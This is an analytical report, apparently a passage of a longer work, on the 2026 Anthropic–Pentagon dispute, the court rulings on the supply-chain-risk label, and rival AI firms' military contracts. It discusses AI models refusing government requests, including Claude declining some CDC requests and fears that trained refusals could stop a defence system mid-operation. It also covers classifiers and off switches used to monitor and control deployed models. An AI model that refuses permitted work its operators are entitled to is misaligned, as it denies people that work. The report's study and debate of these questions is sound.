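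Changing suppliers also requires new testing. The Air Force says in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that its standard allows engineers to update mission software "without impacting airworthiness". That should save a lot of work, but airworthiness means only that the aircraft can still fly safely. Testers must separately check whether the new version can tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The Patriot missile that destroyed the Tornado flew properly, but its target was a friendly aircraft. Helfrich wants developers to respond to operators "every single day", but more frequent software changes will make it harder to test each version thoroughly.

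The Air Force owns the interface, but data could still tie it to one supplier. It is buying licences for the mission software, and a licence normally leaves the code with the company. After three years of flights and pilots' corrections, the main supplier may also have much better training data than its rivals. Whether the Air Force can give that data to a competitor will matter as much as whether the competitor's program fits the aircraft. The Pentagon has a poor record on data rights. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the F-35 and other major weapons and found that the Pentagon lacked a comprehensive strategy for problems with data rights and sole-source contracts, Defense Daily reported.

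Few competitors may be left by then. White has encouraged companies that lose to keep developing their software and try again, but they may have to pay for it themselves. Lockheed Martin can afford that more easily than a small company. An alternative supplier is useful in a dispute only if its software is nearly ready when the Air Force needs it.

Pilots will also have to learn how each new program behaves, and what they learn about one company's program may not apply well to its replacement. Jensen wants pilots to be able to ask a language model after a flight why the drone acted as it did, but the model might give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what the mission software computed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has a more modest tool that lets pilots search the data from a flight, which can show when a drone turned but not necessarily why.

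Despite these problems, the Air Force is in a better position than Ukraine with Starlink, because it has other suppliers under contract and has shown that it can change software on the same aircraft. The government's order to use several AI suppliers is based on similar reasoning.

It is less clear that decision sovereignty makes human control more meaningful. Israel's army reportedly chose for itself how many civilian deaths to accept and how little checking to require, and no supplier's refusal stopped it. The reviews and logs that Wei and Shu propose might have exposed hurried approvals, but a state that controls the rules can also relax them. If a designer's reasons can count too, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold, a supplier's refusal may itself be a form of human control. Replaceable software makes it easier for a state to overcome such a refusal, whether the operation it blocks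 is lawful or wrongful.

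## Anthropic and the Pentagon: may a company limit what a military does with its product?

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for everything the law allows, insisting on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon ordered Claude out of its systems and declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it had normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Two courts have since ruled on that decision, with opposite results.

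### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

Most of the undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which allowed it to support classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

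Claude Gov had looser terms of use than the commercial product. By January 2026 the Pentagon could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had worked under them without recording any supply chain risk.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general AI tools. The Pentagon demanded the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

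That month American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites Al Jazeera reporting that they used Claude in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later told the court that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Lin's order does not name the operation, so it may not have been the one in Venezuela.

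Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

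On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a cloud company that served the Pentagon from renting computers to Anthropic.

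The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it received a notice that day but did not see one of the determinations until 19 March.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In the meantime American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System.

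### Anthropic's case

Amodei's main argument about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Language models make mistakes, which are more dangerous when a model acts with little supervision. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

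Engineers can test Anthropic's claim that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which helps Anthropic but also helps the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing and senior approval before the armed forces field most autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon can reply that these reviews ought to show whether Claude is ready. Anthropic can answer that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive. But a ban based on unreliability should end once the model is reliable. Anthropic also said that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", a reason that would still apply to a reliable model.

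Amodei argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an official may lawfully read what one person posts in public, but until recently no agency had enough staff to read what everyone posts and compile a profile of each person. An AI model could do this. "All lawful uses" therefore offers little protection where Congress has not yet written a rule. Congress should write one, but a company is not obliged to supply the means of surveillance before Congress acts.

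Anthropic also argued that it was free to choose its terms of sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted to take command. But the offer was less useful in practice than it sounded, because Claude was already on classified networks and Michael had no quick replacement.

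### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's announcement was full of insults, but it contained a serious argument. The president and Congress decide how the country fights, and voters can remove them but not "unelected tech executives". Hegseth argued that a supplier should therefore not forbid any lawful use of force.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, made this argument more carefully. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This version is harder to answer than Hegseth's because Thayer would leave Anthropic free to refuse, provided it does so before the military depends on the company.

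Letting each supplier set limits also creates a practical problem. If every company that works on the Maven Smart System had its own policy, officers would have to follow the strictest policy on each point and guess how the company that wrote it would interpret it. The wording of Anthropic's two exceptions is also open to dispute. Definitions differ on whether a drone that hunts for radar vehicles in a chosen area is "fully autonomous", and a commander could not wait for Anthropic's lawyers to settle the question.

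Michael says something close to this came up in the negotiations. In his account, Anthropic's leaders said on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for permission to depart from one of the two limits. His memo described this as demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over anything except the prohibited uses, and the call would have allowed exceptions to a ban that otherwise had none. Even so, if an officer's case fell near the line, a company would have been deciding it in the middle of a battle.

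Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News reported. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted it little at the time. But Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, and according to the Pentagon's unreleased targeting doctrine, the armed forces may need them, so the limit on weapons could have become important before the contract ended.

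### Was it a veto?

The way Anthropic delivers Claude limits its control over how the Pentagon uses it. Unlike SpaceX, which can cut a drone's connection in flight, Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and has no access to it afterwards. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, change a model once it is in use or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to use it.

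Claude Gov contains a program that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. The company therefore had no way to detect a breach of its terms on a classified network. If it learned of one in some other way, it could complain, sue or decline to supply the next model.

Refusals that a developer has trained into a model are different because they happen on the spot, with nobody to appeal to. The company's openness and good intentions would not help a commander in that situation. "Veto" is a poor word for a contract clause that the supplier cannot monitor, but it fits a trained refusal better, and the appeals court later made this the centre of its ruling.

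Anthropic had offered to leave, and the Pentagon could still have ended the contract and bought from another supplier. That would have respected both Anthropic's freedom to set terms and the government's authority over war. The lawsuits are about Hegseth's decision to go further and tell other companies to avoid Anthropic too.

### Two statutes with different wording

Hegseth made two designations at once, under separate laws:

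| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 and 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
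| Who heard the challenge | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September |

Both laws require the secretary to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to sue twice because the 2018 law provides for challenges in the D.C. Circuit, with a 60-day deadline. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

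The first rulings differed. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges openly doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth's judgment.

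### Judge Lin's ruling

In his memo, Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto" and that this met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed because § 3252 concerns an adversary who might subvert a system, which she read to mean hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them by email. She reasoned that the law's limits would mean nothing if the secretary could use it against any supplier he found difficult to trust.

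She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. The under secretary for intelligence should have produced the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, produced it instead, one working day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The law also required Hegseth to discuss less intrusive alternatives in his letters to six congressional committees, but he wrote that none would work and did not discuss any.

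Anthropic's constitutional claim was that the government had punished it for speaking. The test has three parts, and Lin found that Anthropic met all of them:

1. The company's speech was protected. Amodei had argued in an essay, an interview and a public statement about how governments should use AI, which is a matter of public concern.
2. The government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking. Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone.
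3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response. Michael's memo counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen, and the sanctions came the day after Amodei's statement.

The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin held that it had not shown this. Officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, told the company after the designation that a deal was close, or discussed working with it on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports from April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Mythos.

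Lin's reading of the word "strong-arm" is open to question. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, and she took this to mean pressuring it in public. But Trump's post went on to accuse the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service, which sounds more like a complaint about the contract. Her other evidence is stronger, especially the breadth of the sanctions. The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without cutting Anthropic off from every military contractor, and its lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order that cutoff.

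Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without first warning it or giving it a chance to respond. But she rejected the company's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken either no final action or no action at all. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from a competitor.

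### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with the broader words of the 2018 law. They read "any person" to include an American company with good intentions. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that shaped what the model would and would not do, and the majority considered this manipulation of the product's design and operation. They reasoned that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, so the Pentagon did not have to prove one. The National Law Review has the fullest account of their reasoning.

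Katsas then explained that this was a risk to national security because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A missile defence crew that depended on Claude would have seconds to act, and people could die if Claude refused.

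The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break because checking Claude's use system by system would have taken time and money and left the outcome uncertain. It doubted that the label had done much extra damage to Anthropic, whose valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. It also rejected the constitutional claims, reasoning that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the Pentagon had to move quickly, and that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

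Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a common rule that a general phrase at the end of a list in a statute takes its meaning from the items before it. She argued that "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. On the majority's reading, a contractor could either agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

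The list gives some support to each side. A supplier might "extract data" for innocent reasons, which helps the majority. But if "manipulate" covers every change a supplier makes, malicious or not, it is hard to see why Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function". Henderson's reading gives that word a purpose, and it fits a law that Congress wrote with hostile suppliers in mind. The majority can answer that Congress had § 3252 available as a model and chose broader terms.

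### Where the courts disagree about the facts

Much of the conflict between the two rulings comes from differences between the statutes they applied. Section 3252 concerns adversaries, while the other statute covers any person, so the same conduct can fall under the second but not the first. Katsas accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile motive under § 3252, and neither court concluded that Anthropic had sabotaged anything.

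The two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Both knew that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years while the Pentagon kept buying its product. Katsas inferred from this that officials did not mind the campaigning and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for years. In her view, a public quarrel was the new element in early 2026.

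Each explanation may account for a different part of what happened. Anthropic's refusal is reason enough for the Pentagon to drop Claude, and the Pentagon would probably have done so whatever Amodei had told the press. But the refusal does not explain why the housing finance regulator also had to drop Claude, or why a military contractor could not use it for civilian work. Lin reviewed those wider measures along with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from the military's supply chain, so each court's account of the motive fits its own case better than the other court's.

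The two courts also differ on how far training gives Anthropic control. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Its remaining concern was the next version. At a hearing before Lin on 30 July, which Roger Parloff covered for the legal site Lawfare, the government raised the possibility of undisclosed guardrails. Lin replied in her ruling that the Pentagon tests each model with the kinds of requests it expects to make, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden change. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply new versions.

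Each court left part of this question unaddressed. Tests reveal a refusal only if someone tries a request that triggers it, and testers cannot try every request that might come up in a war, so the Pentagon's concern is reasonable. But testing has the same limit for every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought instead. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. Anthropic differed from the other companies in its stated wish to limit two uses, and whether that makes a hidden refusal more likely is a judgment about the company's character.

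The evidence of past refusals is thin. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit treated refusals of government requests as support for the Pentagon's fears. It also thought the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure how Claude would perform. According to Lin, that dispute amounted to one executive's question, which Amodei had since answered.

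Finally, Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagree about whether the Pentagon had time to hear Anthropic before it acted. Lin saw no emergency, because Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use and the Pentagon tests each new one and decides when to deploy it. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's 18 August decision about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under that decision, the government had to give notice and hear a reply before it attached such a label, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. Five weeks later the same court held that the Pentagon did not have to give Anthropic notice and a chance to reply in advance. The war with Iran may justify the difference, but a six-month phase-out is hard to reconcile with urgency.

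### What the rulings mean for other suppliers

The designation under the 2018 law is in force for now, so contractors may not use Claude on the Pentagon contracts it covers. The limits of that rule are unclear. The National Law Review gives the example of a payroll or accounting tool that runs on Claude at a company that also makes weapons, and expects some contractors to remove all Anthropic products to be safe. If many do, they will bring about part of the boycott that Lin found unlawful.

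The D.C. Circuit's reading could apply to ordinary products. A company that rents out software can usually cut off a customer who does not pay, and one that sends out updates can change what its product does. The same article argues that the government could now treat either ability as a supply chain risk. Another National Law Review article concludes that the ruling may let officials use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose usage limits conflict with military needs.

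A secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. These conditions should protect a company that only sends out updates, but they are less reassuring for one that has refused a demand from the secretary, because the secretary makes the findings and the court showed little willingness to question them.

AI developers are especially exposed because they all train their models to prefer some answers and avoid others, which on the majority's reading means each has manipulated its product. Anthropic differs from the rivals that reached agreements with the Pentagon mainly in having refused the contract term. The ruling may also reward companies for staying silent about the limits they train into their models. A company that describes those limits openly gives the government evidence for a designation, while one that doesn't is harder to accuse,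 even though it leaves the military with a less predictable product.

Lin's ruling gives suppliers some protection, mainly against punishment for what they say and against sanctions that reach beyond military systems. But a district judge's decision does not bind other courts. The 2018 law sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, so that court's reading will shape later cases unless its full bench, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it. A supplier that refuses a term and also criticises the Pentagon will now struggle to prove in that court that it was excluded because of the criticism.

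On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). It also argued that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation and departed from the court's own precedents on due process (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November and told the court that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By early December there was no sign of a decision or a settlement.

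In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected an appeal of her August decision too.

The two sides do not sound close to agreement. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing Anthropic's standard commercial terms or an earlier negotiating position, but on the undisputed evidence the company had agreed to drop everything except its limits on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

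A victory for Anthropic at the full D.C. Circuit would lift the ban on contractors using Claude, but it would not put Claude back on military networks, because the Pentagon can still decline to buy a product whose terms it dislikes.

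## What the other AI companies agreed with the Pentagon

While Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, its competitors were agreeing to put their models on classified networks. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but says it secured both limits Anthropic had wanted and added a third. Whether those limits forbid anything the law allows depends on their exact wording. The public can read some of it because OpenAI published several clauses and a lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release older contracts, many of them heavily blacked out. In June 2026 the White House also demanded that no supplier be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on.

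### The July 2025 agreements

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that The Intercept, an American news site, obtained with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages contain prototype agreements that the Pentagon made in mid-2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as well as later changes to those agreements.

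The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced an award of up to $200 million for each company. It may have committed much less. HigherGov lists the potential value of OpenAI's award as $1,999,999, about 1% of the announced figure.

The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The stated purpose covers almost any military use, so it doesn't show whether the companies expected their models to help choose targets.

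All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision under which the company and the Pentagon give each other data. This makes the agreements closer to joint development than to an ordinary sale of software. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that the documents seemed to be the first to spell out how closely the companies and the Pentagon worked together. She also thinks they cast doubt on the companies' stated limits, because firms that promised not to build autonomous weapons had signed contracts to build "autonomous systems". But an AI agent that orders spare parts by itself is also an autonomous system, and the CDAO had announced the awards as a way to develop agents for many kinds of work. The visible text doesn't settle whether she is right, though the blacked-out passages might support her.

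A change to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026 gives the company's engineers a larger role. They are to help government staff install and use the system, and the Pentagon can send them to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations in each region. The government blacked out the document's entire "System Oversight" section. Biddle found no such section in the Google and xAI papers, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, which may contain one.

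### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One released document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a separate paper signed by both sides on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted this version of the contract.

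OpenAI says it never did. According to its spokesman, the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final agreement leaves it out. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. (It is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

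The released papers can't show who is right, because the government blacked out the matching section of the 27 February version. But by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. The request is understandable, since a model trained for the public may refuse to discuss air strikes at all, which would make it useless to a targeting staff. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, fears that "minimal refusal" means few safeguards or none. The phrase could mean that or just fewer mistaken refusals, because it sets no rate and doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from those that protect someone.

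### What "all lawful uses" permits

In a January 2026 memo quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to add the "any lawful use" clause to AI contracts and told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". As Defense One (2026) explains, an attack involving AI then has to meet only the legal standard that applies to any other use of force.

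That standard includes the law of war, the Constitution and the surveillance statutes, but not a company's published rules. The Pentagon's own policies are harder to classify, because officials must follow them while they are in force but can rewrite them without Congress's approval.

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that a standard of all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to abuses of civil liberties and harm to civilians (Warren, 2026). As examples, she noted that the Pentagon regularly buys commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, and that no law forbids it to use lethal autonomous weapons.

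In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers are the first to decide whether a use is lawful. Their decisions often concern secret operations, so a supplier that reads the law differently may never learn that a disputed use took place. The Pentagon can reply that the same is true of every weapon it buys, and that courts and Congress exist to correct its lawyers. That reply is fair where the law is settled, but weaker on AI surveillance, where there are few rulings to apply.

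### OpenAI's three limits

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as scoring citizens.

The contract language on the same web page is more conditional. It allows the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes, consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. The military sets its own operational requirements, so that condition does not limit it. The contract also forbids the Pentagon from letting the model direct autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

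To see what such a condition does, imagine a Pentagon policy that requires an officer to approve every target an AI model picks. A company could write its limit in three ways:

| The company's limit | While the policy is in force | After the Pentagon repeals it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack without an officer's approval where Pentagon policy requires one | An officer must approve | The model's choice is enough |
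| No attack without the approval that the policy required on the day of signing | An officer must approve | An officer must still approve |
| No attack without an officer's approval | An officer must approve | An officer must still approve |

The three limits look the same on the day of signing, but they depend on the rules in different ways. The first restates whatever the rules are at the time. The second keeps the rules as they stood at signing, including any exceptions. The third would bind the Pentagon even if it had never had a policy.

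OpenAI's clause on weapons is worded like the first example, but it may forbid even less, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. But OpenAI says its protections would survive a change in the laws and policies, because its contract refers to them "as they exist today".

Jeremy Howard and Luke Versweyveld of the AI company Answer.AI conclude in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that OpenAI's reading appears to be wrong, citing 150 years of Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contracts. The published contract text mostly supports them. Only one of its sentences on weapons gives a date. That sentence cites the directive of 25 January 2023 as requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so OpenAI can plausibly argue that the 2023 testing standard stays in force. The sentence about human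 control has no date. This difference began to matter in June, when Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive.

A contractual limit that only restates the law still has some value to a company. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model to break the law, it would also breach the contract. OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract, though it would first have to find out about the violation.

OpenAI obtained more on surveillance than on any other issue. After public criticism, it announced additional contract language on 2 March. The new text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon "understands" this to rule out deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. Much of that buying is legal today, so this limit appears to go beyond the law, and it addresses the gap that worried Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The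 words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the limit. An analyst who searches a bulk dataset for foreign agents will also see Americans in it, and Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI reported this assurance but did not quote a clause for it.

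The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI might know its limits are meaningless and have included them for good publicity, or it might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. Tech Policy Press asked why the administration accepted from OpenAI what it had called an attempt to seize "veto power" when it came from Anthropic. The wording suggests that this was partly because Anthropic wanted to prohibit some lawful uses, while OpenAI accepted lawful use as the standard and tied most of its limits to the law. Personal hostility may explain the rest, but the contracts aren't enough to establish that.

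### Safeguards that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI argues that its technical controls protect its limits on use better than contract terms would. The model runs only in the cloud, never on a drone or another device in the field. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the programs around the model, including classifiers that check requests and answers for forbidden uses. It says it will not supply a version without guardrails. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also stay involved.

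Anthropic, by contrast, hands over a finished model and cannot see how the Pentagon uses it. If the classifiers work as OpenAI describes, OpenAI could detect a breach without relying on news reports.

OpenAI's argument from cloud deployment is less convincing. It says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, and that is true of a drone that must keep flying after jamming cuts its link. But a model in a data centre could pick a target from satellite images and send the coordinates to a missile unit. If no person made a decision in between, the system would select and attack targets without human action. OpenAI's ban on putting its models on field devices would not prevent this, though its classifiers might detect it.

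OpenAI presents the engineers as a safeguard, while the contract describes them as helping the military use the system. They could do both, but like Microsoft's cleared staff, they may be legally barred from telling headquarters what they learn.

### Google's terms and the eight agreements of May

Google accepted looser terms in April 2026, according to press reports. In the reported contract, described in a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, both sides agree that the government "should not" use the system for mass surveillance inside the United States or in autonomous weapons unless people exercise "appropriate" oversight and control. The contract gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Reuters could not verify the wording.

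Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His criticism fits the reported text, because "should not" usually expresses a recommendation and "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to judge how much oversight is enough. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said that giving the government access to commercial models on standard terms was a responsible approach. Google had dropped its ban on weapons work a year earlier.

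On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Oracle joined the list a few hours after the rest (Breaking Defense, 2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that all eight will deploy their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". It presents having several suppliers as a way to avoid depending on any one of them.

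The phrase "lawful operational use" applies to eight companies in very different businesses. NVIDIA is best known for chips and Oracle for databases and cloud services, so neither has a model developer's reasons to worry about which requests a chatbot will fulfill. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. It is unclear from the announcement whether the eight signed identical terms. Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight narrower language than it offered Anthropic. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those it had agreed to by 28 February. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether "lawful operational use" replaced OpenAI's limits or applies alongside them.

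### The rule against switching off

Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, shifted the focus from how the military may use a model to whether a company can stop that use. Section 2(c) of the White House text requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of" an AI system on which American forces depend, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it. A phrase about the government's "knowledge and approval" qualifies this requirement.

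The grammar leaves it unclear what that phrase applies to. If it applies only to modifications, no company could have an off switch even with permission. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies it to disabling and degrading as well, which is more workable and probably what was intended.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reported that the memorandum bars companies from disabling their models, but it instructs agencies to prevent this "through contractual clauses or other means". A company is bound once it signs such a clause. Because section 2(c) concerns what a company is able to do, a promise never to use an off switch might not be enough. The Pentagon would be safer with a tested copy of the model on servers that the supplier can't reach.

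Anthropic can't shut down or alter a model after delivery, so its method already complies with the rule on those points. OpenAI's method is harder to fit, because a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use, and OpenAI claims the right to update its classifiers at its own discretion. The Pentagon could approve each update in advance, but OpenAI would then no longer have full discretion over its main safeguard. Google's reported promise to change its filters on request fits the rule easily.

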